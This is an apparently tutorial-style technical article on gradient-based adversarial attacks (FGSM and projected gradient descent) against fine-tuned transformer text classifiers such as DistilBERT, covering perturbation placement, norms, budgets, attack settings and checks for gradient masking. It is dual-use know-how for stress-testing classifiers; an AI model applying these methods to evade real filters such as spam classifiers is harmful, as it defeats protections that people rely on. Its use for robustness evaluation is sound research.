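# Gradient-based attacks on transformer text classifiers at small perturbation budgets

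## How a transformer classifies text, and what an attacker can change

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. Since about 2018, a common way to build one has been to take a transformer (a type of neural network) already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on labelled examples. Classifiers built this way are accurate, but an attacker who studies the network can choose small changes to the input that make it fail.

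One way to measure this weakness is to change the vectors that the model computes from the text, and leave the text alone. A transformer first turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attacker with a copy of the model can use it to compute a direction in which to shift these vectors, then shift them until the label changes. It is harder to tell how closely the shifted vectors correspond to anything a person could type. That depends on which vectors the attacker changes and by how much, so it helps to follow one sentence through the whole model first.

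### One review, from text to loss

Jay Alammar's tutorial *A Visual Guide to Using BERT for the First Time* (2021) uses the example "a visually stunning rumination on love". The phrase comes from a longer sentence in SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, each labelled 1 for positive or 0 for negative. The full sentence is labelled 1.

The classifier is DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, which Google researchers introduced in *BERT* (2018). Much of the research on attacking text classifiers uses BERT or a related model.

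**Tokenization.** The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives BERT's default vocabulary as 30,522 tokens. Common words stay whole, and rarer ones may be split into several tokens. The tokenizer also adds a special classification token at the start and a separator token at the end. It then replaces each token with an integer, so the model processes integers rather than letters. For example, the classification token becomes 101, "a" becomes 1037, "love" becomes 2293 and the separator becomes 102.

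**Embedding lookup.** Each integer picks out one row of a table. This row, called the token embedding, holds 768 numbers that the model learned in training. *Transformer Teardown* (2024), a walk-through of this same classifier that prints the intermediate numbers, shows the row for "love" beginning 0.0594, −0.0236, −0.0021. The row is the same in every sentence that contains the word.

**Position vectors.** Nothing in that row records where "love" stood in the sentence, so the model adds a second vector from a table with one row per position. BERT learns this table too, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, and the original transformer did not. (BERT also adds a third vector, which marks whether a token belongs to the first or the second of two texts. DistilBERT does without it.)

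**Layer normalization.** The model now rescales each token's vector. If $x$ is the vector, $\mu$ the mean of its 768 entries and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, the output is

$$y_k = \gamma_k \frac{x_k - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_k,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The effect on scale is large. In the example sentence of *Transformer Teardown*, "I love ice cream", the first entry for "love" is about 0.048 once the model has added the position vector, and 1.451 after normalization.

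**Transformer layers.** The vectors then go through a stack of identical layers, twelve of them in the smaller of the two original BERT models. Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, in which the model computes three new vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of the key's length, and puts the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the average of all the values under those weights. This is how the vector for "love" can come to depend on "stunning". DistilBERT runs twelve such computations side by side in each layer, each with vectors of 64 numbers. The second part is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. After each part the model adds the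 result to what went in and normalizes again:

$$Y = \mathrm{Norm}(X + \mathrm{Attention}(X)), \qquad Z = \mathrm{Norm}(Y + \mathrm{FFN}(Y)).$$

**Logits.** The classifier uses only the classification token's vector from the final layer's output. According to *MaxPoolBERT* (2025), this vector has to contain all the information the classifier needs from the whole sequence. A change to the vector for "love" can therefore affect the label only through attention. A final linear layer turns the classification token's 768 numbers into one raw score per label, called a logit. According to *BERT*, this layer's weights are the only new parameters in fine-tuning, although fine-tuning also adjusts all the existing ones.

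**Softmax and loss.** Hugging Face's online course lesson *Behind the pipeline* runs the same classifier on another positive sentence and gets logits of −1.5607 for negative and 1.6123 for positive. If the film review had the same logits, softmax would turn them into probabilities of 0.0402 for negative and 0.9598 for positive. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, here $-\ln 0.9598 \approx 0.041$. If the correct label were negative, the loss would be about 3.2.

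Training changes the weights to lower this loss. An attack then keeps those weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. Backpropagation computes how the loss responds to each weight, and it can also compute how the loss responds to each entry of each token's vector. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, uses this second gradient to raise the loss in small steps.

### Where the perturbation goes in

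An attacker working on vectors can add a perturbation to the token embeddings just after lookup or to the output of the first layer normalization. Adding it after the position vectors but before normalization is the same as adding it at lookup, because the model only sums the vectors before normalization. Perturbing at lookup and perturbing after normalization are both loosely called "perturbing the embeddings", but they are different experiments.

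Every entry of the looked-up vectors that *Transformer Teardown* prints is smaller than 0.1 in absolute value, while entries after normalization reach about 1.5. A change of 0.1 per entry would therefore be larger in size than any of the original entries at lookup, but fairly modest after normalization.

Normalization also cancels some perturbations. If the attacker adds the same constant to all 768 entries before normalization, subtracting the mean removes it exactly. Stretching the whole vector before normalization has almost no effect either, because dividing by $\sigma$ undoes it. If the attacker makes either change after normalization, it reaches the first attention block without being canceled.

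A perturbation budget, the largest perturbation allowed, has little meaning until the experimenter says where in the model it applies, because that choice changes every later result, including the accuracy under attack. The experimenter should also say whether the attack may alter the vectors of the classification and separator tokens, which the tokenizer inserts and no writer controls.

### Adversarial examples, access and size

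An adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies although it is very close to one that the model classifies correctly. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) write this closeness condition as $\rho(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original, $x'$ the altered version, $\rho$ a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ the budget. The distance measure is a proxy for human judgement, since a person reading $x'$ should still give it the same label as $x$.

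In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) caution in *Elephant in the Room* that some black-box attacks still rely on the model's scores, while a deployed classifier may return only the label.

White-box access doesn't determine what an attacker can change. For example, a spammer who downloads a spam filter's public weights can compute every gradient but can still only send e-mails as text.

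For perturbations of vectors, $\rho$ is nearly always one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ and an L∞ norm of 0.4.

The L∞ and L2 norms of a perturbation are nearly equal when it has two entries, but they can differ widely when it has 768. Moving every entry of one token's embedding by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$. Doing the same to ten tokens raises the total L2 norm to about 0.88. "ε = 0.01" could therefore describe any of several very different attacks unless the paper also states which norm it uses and whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole input.

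### Margin, and two ways to count failures

The margin of an example is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. With the logits above and a true label of positive, the margin is 1.6123 − (−1.5607) = 3.173. The model misclassifies an example when its margin is negative, so an attack has to push the margin below zero. Guo and colleagues' attack minimizes $\max(\text{margin} + \kappa, 0)$, which reaches zero once the highest logit of any wrong class exceeds the correct class's logit by at least $\kappa$.

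In Hugging Face's lesson, the model also classifies "I hate this so much!" as negative with probability 0.9995, compared with 0.9598 for positive in the earlier example. Both probabilities are close to 1, but the margins are 7.5 and 3.2. A large margin doesn't guarantee safety, because it measures the difference between outputs, while the attacker changes the input. If the logits change steeply around a sentence, a small perturbation can erase a large margin.

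Two metrics commonly summarize an attack's effect over a whole test set. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test examples that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct examples that the attack turns into errors. If a model classifies 90 of 100 examples correctly and the attack turns 45 of those 90 into errors, accuracy under attack is 45 out of 100, or 45%, and attack success rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%.

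Two models with the same accuracy under attack can have very different attack success rates. A classifier that drops from 60 correct answers out of 100 to 45 also has an accuracy under attack of 45%, but the attack worked on only a quarter of the examples it could have flipped.

Two of the datasets Guo and colleagues use recur in this literature. AG News contains short news items, each labelled with one of four topics. IMDB contains full-length film reviews labelled positive or negative. Their attack, which uses gradients but outputs real tokens, reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. On each dataset, that is a success rate of roughly 97% among the texts BERT classified correctly before the attack.

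### Pixels can move slightly, tokens cannot

Researchers first developed these methods on images, where small changes are easy to make. A pixel's brightness is typically a number between 0 and 255, and raising it by one produces another valid image that nobody could distinguish from the original.

Adding 1 to the integer for "love", 2293, gives 2294, which is whatever token happens to come next in the vocabulary. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes this in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a token swaps one such vector for another, and no valid text lies between them.

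A small perturbation is also less certain to preserve the correct label in text than in images. Changing each pixel in a picture of a panda by a tiny amount still leaves a picture of a panda, so a small norm more or less guarantees that the correct label has not changed. Inserting "not" into a review adds only one token but may reverse the opinion. Xu and colleagues give the subtler example of replacing "good" with "tolerable". Researchers who propose an attack on text therefore have to show that the original label is still correct for the altered text, and that the text still reads as language.

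A token-level attack replaces, inserts or deletes tokens, and its output is a text. An embedding-space attack adds a continuous vector to the embeddings, which allows small steps that are impossible with discrete tokens, but the resulting table of numbers need not correspond to any text.

Comparing results from optimized attacks with results from unoptimized edits can mislead. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) ran gradient attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits and saw large losses of accuracy. It also made mild surface edits to messages going into a DistilBERT spam filter. Those edits shifted the filter's probabilities only modestly, and no spam message in the displayed examples passed as legitimate. These results don't establish that text classifiers are sturdier than image classifiers, because only the digits faced an optimized attack, and the difference may be due as much to the attacks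 as to the models.

At small budgets, embedding-space attacks differ greatly from edits to real text. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the L∞ distance from every token embedding in BERT-tiny, a very small BERT, to its nearest neighbour. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The perturbations they study, 0.001 to 0.002, are too small to turn one token into another, and they say they are modelling continuous perturbations, not word substitutions. They call this the standard threat model in transformer verification, which tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget can change a model's behaviour.

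An embedding-space attack mainly measures how far a classifier's internal vectors must move, in the worst direction the attacker can find, before its answer changes. It is not very realistic as a threat model, because an attacker who can only type text cannot change those vectors directly, and one who can write to them could, in most systems one can imagine, overwrite the label.

Robustness to embedding perturbations implies robustness to word replacements only at larger budgets. If a model withstands every perturbation in a region that contains the embeddings of all permitted replacement words, it also withstands those replacements. This inference doesn't hold when the region contains no token except the original. A model can then fail within the region even if no nearby text fools it, or withstand every perturbation there and still misclassify the text after a single well-chosen synonym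 replacement.

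## Projected gradient attacks on token embeddings

Let $X$ be the table of embeddings that a classifier looks up for a text, with one row of 768 numbers per token, and let $y$ be the correct label. An embedding-space attack adds a second table $\delta$ of the same shape. The attacker would like the $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(X+\delta), y),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

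Nobody knows how to solve this problem exactly for a transformer of ordinary size. With 768-dimensional embeddings, $\delta$ has 7,680 entries even for a ten-token sentence, and the loss can have many separate peaks inside the allowed set. Practical attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find any $\delta$ that changes the label, even if it doesn't maximize the loss.

An attack can prove that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. If the attack finds a $\delta$ within the budget that flips the label, anyone can confirm it by running the model on $X+\delta$. If it finds nothing, either no such $\delta$ exists or the attack missed it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst allowed perturbation, and a badly run attack makes that bound looser.

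### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack comes from work on images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its linear approximation. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then for a small $\delta$

$$L(X+\delta) \approx L(X) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i,$$

where the sum runs over every entry of the table. Maximizing the right-hand side is easy. Under an L∞ limit each entry may move by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of what the others do, so the best choice is $+\epsilon$ wherever $g_i$ is positive and $-\epsilon$ wherever it is negative:

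$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one backward pass through the model and raises the approximated loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. An L2 limit instead bounds the perturbation's total length, so the best perturbation points along the gradient. It equals $\epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$ and raises the approximated loss by $\epsilon \|g\|_2$.

By the same derivation, changes too small to matter individually can add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the sign perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while the perturbation's L∞ norm stays at $\epsilon$. A 20-token text has 15,360 embedding entries. If the margin were linear and its gradient had an average absolute value of 0.01 per entry (an illustrative figure), moving every entry by 0.01 in its worst direction would lower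 the margin by $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 15{,}360 \approx 1.5$. That is about half of DistilBERT's logit margin of 3.17 on a positive film review.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. They took this as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

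That explanation is disputed. It assumes that an input and its FGSM counterpart lie in one region where the network's output is a linear function of its input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that it did not hold, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. I don't think an attacker needs to settle the theoretical question, though. The gradient at $X$ is a good guide close to $X$ but may be a poor one further out, which is a reason to compute it more than once.

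### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, the attack projects $\delta$ back to the nearest point inside it. (The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss.) *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) made PGD the reference attack for image classifiers and described FGSM as a single step of the same scheme. Some of the paper's PGD perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. FGSM cannot find those because it uses only that first gradient.

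For a text classifier the procedure looks like this:

```
input:  classifier f in evaluation mode, embeddings X, correct label y
        mask M (1 for entries the attack may change, 0 for the rest)
        budget ε, step size α, number of steps K, number of restarts R

for r = 1 to R:
    δ ← M × (zero, or a random point in the allowed set)
    for k = 1 to K:
        g ← M × gradient of loss(f(X + δ), y) with respect to δ
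        δ ← project(δ + α × step(g))
        if f(X + δ) predicts a label other than y:
            return δ
return "nothing found"
```

The norm determines the two functions. For L∞, the step uses only signs and the projection clips each entry separately:

$$\mathrm{step}(g) = \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \mathrm{project}(\delta)_i = \min(\max(\delta_i, -\epsilon), \epsilon).$$

For L2, the step has length 1 and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it has grown too long:

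$$\mathrm{step}(g) = \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{project}(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

A projected gradient attack on token embeddings limits only the norm of the perturbation, because embedding values have no fixed valid range. Attacks on images must also clip each pixel to its valid range.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an input has two entries, $x$ and $y$, and the classifier's margin is $3x + 4y$. The input starts at (0.10, 0.05), where the margin is $0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50$. The step size is 0.06 and $\epsilon$ is 0.11. With two classes, raising the loss means lowering the margin, so the attack moves the input against the margin's gradient, (3, 4).

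The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so the L2 step is $-0.06 \times (3, 4)/5 = (-0.036, -0.048)$. The L∞ step is (−0.06, −0.06).

| | L2 perturbation | Margin | L∞ perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.50 | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| After the first step | (−0.036, −0.048) | 0.20 | (−0.06, −0.06) | 0.08 |
| Second step, before projection | (−0.072, −0.096) | −0.10 | (−0.12, −0.12) | −0.34 |
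| Second step, after projection | (−0.066, −0.088) | −0.05 | (−0.11, −0.11) | −0.27 |

After the second step the L2 perturbation has length 0.12, so the projection multiplies it by 0.11/0.12. The L∞ projection clips both entries from −0.12 to −0.11. Both attacks end with a negative margin, so both succeed.

The L∞ attack lowers the margin more because its allowed set is larger. Its final perturbation has an L2 length of about 0.156, well outside the L2 ball. At $\epsilon = 0.09$, only the L∞ attack would change the classification, reaching a margin of −0.13 while L2 PGD would stop at 0.05.

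Because this margin is linear, a single step of size 0.11 would have reached the same points. Taking several steps helps only when the gradient changes between them, as it does in a transformer.

### One ball per token, or one for the whole text

A text is a sequence of vectors rather than a single grid of pixels like an image, so the attacker has to decide what the perturbation budget limits.

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied gradient perturbations to word embeddings before PGD became standard. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. They joined all the word embeddings of a text into one vector and took a single L2 step of length $\epsilon$, so the whole sequence shared one perturbation budget. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, because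 the model could otherwise make a fixed-size perturbation negligible by learning very large embeddings.

They did not intend this as a defence against real attackers. They wanted a classifier that made fewer mistakes on ordinary text.

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied multi-step perturbations to the embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa, a related transformer, again to improve training. They also used a single norm ball to bound the perturbation of the whole sequence. They called their embedding-space adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, but this is true only when the budget is large enough to reach other tokens' embeddings.

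*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead limits each token's perturbation separately, with $\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$.

A per-token budget and a sequence budget are identical under L∞, because the largest entry in the whole table is also the largest entry of some row. They can differ greatly under L2, because if each of $n$ tokens may move by $\epsilon$, the total L2 perturbation can reach $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, the IMDB reviews average 239 words and the Rotten Tomatoes snippets average 20. Counting one token per word, a per-token budget allows a total of about $15.5\epsilon$ for a review of average length and $4.5\epsilon$ for a snippet of average length, while a sequence budget allows $\epsilon$ for both.

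If one ball constrains the whole input, the attacker can use the entire budget on a single decisive token. Per-token balls instead let each token's embedding move by up to $\epsilon$, regardless of how far the others move. To run L2 PGD with per-token balls, the attacker normalizes the gradient and rescales the perturbation separately for each token.

Papers do not always make clear which norm the projection uses. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) describes a projection that clips $\delta$ to within $\pm\epsilon$, which suggests L∞, but reports an L2 limit of 0.003. Even for a single token, the L∞ reading can allow a perturbation whose L2 norm is almost 28 times larger.

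"Embedding" can also refer to an encoder's output. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) took one FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.05$ on the output of a BERT encoder, then used a decoder to turn the result back into text for an LSTM classifier. Their $\epsilon$ isn't comparable with a budget on token embeddings.

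### Settings that change the result

**Evaluation mode.** Many transformers are trained with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on every pass. If dropout stays on during an attack, each step optimizes $\delta$ for a different network, as Zhu and colleagues point out. This can weaken the attack, because a perturbation that raised the loss in one network may do little in the next. Dropout can also inflate the count of successful attacks, because it causes some errors by itself that the experimenter may attribute to the attack. Putting the model in evaluation mode turns dropout off and fixes both problems.

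**Padding tokens.** Classifiers usually process texts in batches, with padding tokens added to the shorter ones. With a correct attention mask, padding has no effect on the prediction and receives no gradient. A random start can still add noise to the padding embeddings, which uses up part of the budget when a single L2 ball covers the whole text. If a 20-token text has 108 padding tokens and the noise is spread evenly, the noise on the real tokens has only $\sqrt{20/128} \approx 40\%$ of the total L2 norm. Later steps gradually correct this, but masking the perturbation at padding positions avoids it.

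An attack can either perturb the classification token or leave it unchanged. Both choices are defensible, but they define different attacks. The token's vector passes through the layers by residual connections as well as attention, so an attack that can change it has a more direct route to the output than one limited to ordinary words.

**Starting point.** If the perturbation starts at zero, the first step is identical to a small FGSM step. A random start avoids depending on the gradient at one point. Mądry and colleagues draw starts uniformly from the L∞ ball. Zhu and colleagues draw each entry uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and divide by the square root of the number of entries, which puts the start at an L2 distance of about $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or $0.58\epsilon$, from the original embedding.

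A restart reruns the attack from a new random point. Mądry and colleagues tried $10^5$ restarts on each of several images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, which suggests that restarts increase the loss only slightly on average. But an attack succeeds if any run crosses the decision boundary, so a slight increase can still change the predicted label of an example whose margin was almost zero.

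More recent evidence fits this, but it comes only from image and image-text models. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, perturbed the pixels given to ViT, a transformer that classifies images, and to CLIP, which matches images with captions. They compared each model with a variant that uses a different form of attention. Using three random starts per input raised the attack success rates but did not change the overall comparison between the variants. The same may not hold for token embeddings, but checking a given classifier with a few restarts takes little compute.

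**Steps and step size.** Suppose an experimenter sets $\epsilon = 0.01$ and runs five steps of 0.001 from zero. No entry can move further than $5 \times 0.001 = 0.005$, so the projection never changes anything and the attack uses at most half of its budget. The same bound holds for L2 when each step has length 0.001. The experimenter would report robustness at 0.01 even though the attack only tested perturbations up to 0.005.

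A random start doesn't fix this. If the L∞ attack draws each starting entry uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01 and the gradient's signs stay the same, a quarter of the entries begin more than 0.005 on the wrong side of zero, and five steps are too few to bring them across it. The number of steps times the step size should therefore exceed $\epsilon$ from a zero start and $2\epsilon$ from a random one, so that the attack can cross the whole set.

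That is only a minimum, because a curved loss may need many more steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so papers about training use few steps. Altinisik and colleagues use 3, and Xhonneux and colleagues use 10. For evaluation, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 steps in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), as many as each attack needed to converge. An evaluation that uses the settings of a training paper is likely to be too weak.

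**Loss function.** With two classes and margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. Its gradient is the gradient of the margin times $-1/(1+e^{m})$, which is minus the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. The sign step and the normalized step both discard the magnitude of that factor, so maximizing cross-entropy and minimizing the margin give the same attack.

The factor matters if the attack adds the raw gradient, as in the pseudocode of Altinisik and colleagues. It is 0.04 at a margin of 3.17 and about 0.0005 at a margin of 7.5. If the margin's gradient were the same at both points, the raw step would be about 70 times smaller on the more confident example. The attack might barely move that example, which would then look robust only because the model was confident. In low-precision arithmetic the gradient can round to zero, and then a sign step doesn't move the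 example either.

With more than two classes, the choice of loss can also change the gradient's direction. On AG News, the cross-entropy gradient pushes towards all three wrong topics in proportion to their probabilities, while a margin loss pushes only towards the most probable one, so both are worth running.

### Gradient masking and failed attacks

A model can also defeat the attack without being robust. If a classifier rounds its inputs before using them, for example, its output is constant between rounding thresholds. The gradient there is zero, so PGD makes no progress, yet a slightly larger move crosses a threshold and may change the label. This is called gradient masking, and it leaves the model vulnerable to attacks that search without using its gradients.

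Athalye and colleagues describe three gradient problems that a defence can cause. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of numerical instability or an operation like rounding. Stochastic gradients change from pass to pass because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use because the computation is very deep. The researchers examined nine defences for image classifiers from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on these effects. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the attack limits stated in each defence's paper.

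An ordinary fine-tuned text classifier has no defence, so any gradient masking is probably accidental. Dropout left on during the attack makes the gradients stochastic, and a saturated softmax in low precision makes them vanish. Running too few attack steps also makes accuracy under attack too high, although that is a fault of the attack rather than the model.

Several checks can expose the problem. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applied the list from Athalye and colleagues to an image classifier with a new defence, and its figures show what a passing result looks like:

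| Check | What a working attack should give | Accuracy of the image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Accuracy falls or levels off | 76.81% after 1 step, 44.83% after 40 |
| Larger ε | Accuracy keeps falling | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |
| Effectively unlimited ε | Accuracy reaches zero | 0% |
| Attack made on another model | Weaker than the white-box attack | 70.13%, against 44.83% |
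| Random sampling | Finds nothing that PGD missed | No failures in 100,000 points per example |

The check with an unlimited budget is especially useful for embeddings. With no limit on $\delta$, an attacker could replace the input's embeddings with those of a text from another class, so a perturbation that flips the label exists for practically every input. If accuracy levels off at 30% however large $\epsilon$ becomes, the attack has failed. Raising $\epsilon$ also reveals the mistake with five steps of 0.001, because accuracy from a zero start would be exactly the same at budgets of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1.

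*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds a comparison with gradient-free attacks. These should do worse than gradient-based ones, so if one beats PGD, the gradients are misleading or the PGD settings are bad. One gradient-free attack is Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs. It is part of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Takahashi and colleagues also ran on their image models.

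Random sampling is a weak check of a text classifier's robustness. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random perturbations rarely do much damage even to a fragile model, so the search is expected to find nothing whether or not the model is robust, and the result is informative only if it finds a damaging perturbation.

The comparison with one-step attacks is the hardest to interpret. Athalye and colleagues treat a one-step attack doing better than a many-step attack as a warning sign, since the longer attack has presumably become stuck. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes that it is also suspicious if many steps do much better than one, because it means the gradient at the original input was a poor guide. In its experiments on image models, the networks with unusually large gaps of this kind were two trained on large single-step attacks and one trained with clipped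 gradients.

By that standard, the fall from 76.81% to 44.83% in the table might be a sign of masking, depending on the size of the single step. If one step of full size $\epsilon$ does far less damage than 40 steps, that suggests the first gradient is unhelpful. A smaller step would do little damage to any model because it covers only part of the budget, so the one-step attack in this comparison should always use the whole of $\epsilon$.

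An attack can pass every check without finding the worst perturbation, and Athalye and colleagues say their list of checks may miss some cases of masking. A failed check is easier to act on. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many passes if the model is random, and they substitute a smooth approximation, on the backward pass only, for an operation without a useful gradient. The remedy for an undefended text classifier is usually simpler and consists of turning off dropout, computing in full precision, trying the margin loss, and adding steps until accuracy stops falling.

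## How small a perturbation budget is

A classifier's accuracy under a well-run attack changes with the perturbation budget, so readers need to know how large the budget is to interpret the result. How large a budget is depends on the norm, where the attacker adds the perturbation, and how large the embeddings are at that point.

### Converting between norms

Besides L∞ and L2, some papers use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For a perturbation with $n$ entries,

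$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

All three norms are equal when only one entry changes. They are furthest apart when every entry changes by the same amount, and a signed gradient attack usually ends close to that case because each of its steps moves every entry equally far. With 768 entries per token, moving every entry by 0.01 gives these sizes:

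| | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.01 | 0.277 | 7.68 |
| 20 tokens | 0.01 | 1.24 | 153.6 |

No fixed factor converts one kind of budget into another. An L2 budget of 0.277 on one token allows the perturbation in the first row, but it also lets the attacker change a single entry by 0.277, which an L∞ budget of 0.01 forbids.

A model that withstands every perturbation in the L∞ ball of radius 0.01 also withstands every perturbation in the L2 ball of radius 0.01, because the L2 ball lies inside the L∞ ball. For a 20-token text, an L2 guarantee needs a radius of 1.24 to cover the same L∞ ball.

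In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) computed radii within which no perturbation of one word's embedding can change a small transformer's prediction. For a one-layer model trained on Yelp reviews, the average radius was 0.043 in L∞, 0.483 in L2 and 1.809 in L1. The L1 radius is 42 times the L∞ radius for the same model.

### The scale of the embeddings

Suppose someone multiplies the token and position tables of a DistilBERT classifier by 10. Layer normalization cancels the change almost exactly, so the classifier gives practically the same logits on every text. But if $x$ is a token's vector before the change and the attacker adds $\delta$ at lookup, then

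$$\mathrm{Norm}(10x + \delta) = \mathrm{Norm}\left(10\left(x + \tfrac{\delta}{10}\right)\right) = \mathrm{Norm}\left(x + \tfrac{\delta}{10}\right).$$

The attacker now needs a perturbation ten times as large for the same effect. The new model does as well at ε = 0.01 as the old one did at 0.001, so an experimenter who keeps ε fixed would conclude that the new model is more robust, although the two behave identically on all text.

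Adding the perturbation after normalization fixes this problem but leaves a similar one. Suppose we multiply by ten the learned scale γ, the learned shift β, and the weights and bias at the attention block's output, and divide the query, key and value weights by ten. The block's input and output both become ten times larger. The next normalization cancels the difference, so the logits stay the same, but a fixed ε has a tenth of its former effect.

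Training alone gives models embeddings of very different sizes. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of three language models as part of a method for detecting false answers. They calculated the ratio of the total L2 norm of the noise to that of the embeddings. Dividing the noise per entry by this ratio gives the typical size of an embedding entry, shown in the last column below.

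| Model | Noise of 0.001 per entry | Noise of 0.1 per entry | Typical embedding entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.5% of embedding norm | 846% | 0.012 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 1,414% | 0.007 |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 4,715% | 0.002 |

At the default setting of 0.1, the noise added to Llama-3-8B's embeddings was 14 times as long as the embeddings themselves. Liew and colleagues justify their method with a first-order approximation that they claim only for small neighbourhoods of the input, and noise this large falls far outside them. They acknowledge the size of the noise and argue that the detector works about equally well across noise levels, although its score with Llama-2-7B on one question-answering dataset ranged from 0.69 to 0.80.

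Normalizing the embeddings during training, as Miyato and colleagues did, removes the dependence on their scale. For an already trained classifier, it is enough to measure ε relative to a quantity that grows with the embeddings, such as their norm or the distance between them.

### A share of the embedding norm

If every entry of a token's embedding changes by ε, the relative change in the embedding is ε divided by the root-mean-square (RMS) size of its entries, regardless of how many entries there are. Suppose the RMS is 0.05 at lookup, an illustrative value consistent with the DistilBERT entries below 0.1 described earlier. An L∞ budget of 0.01 then allows a relative change of up to 20%. Normalization sets the RMS to 1 before the model applies γ and β, so the same budget at that point allows a change of up to 1%.

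Embedding norms differ from token to token, so the experimenter must also choose between one budget for all tokens, based on a typical norm, and a separate budget for each. Shi and colleagues took the second approach to find the words that matter most to a prediction, dividing their L2 radius for each word by the norm of its embedding. On ten Yelp reviews, the words with the smallest relative radii included "terrible", "great" and "best", and those with the largest were mostly full stops.

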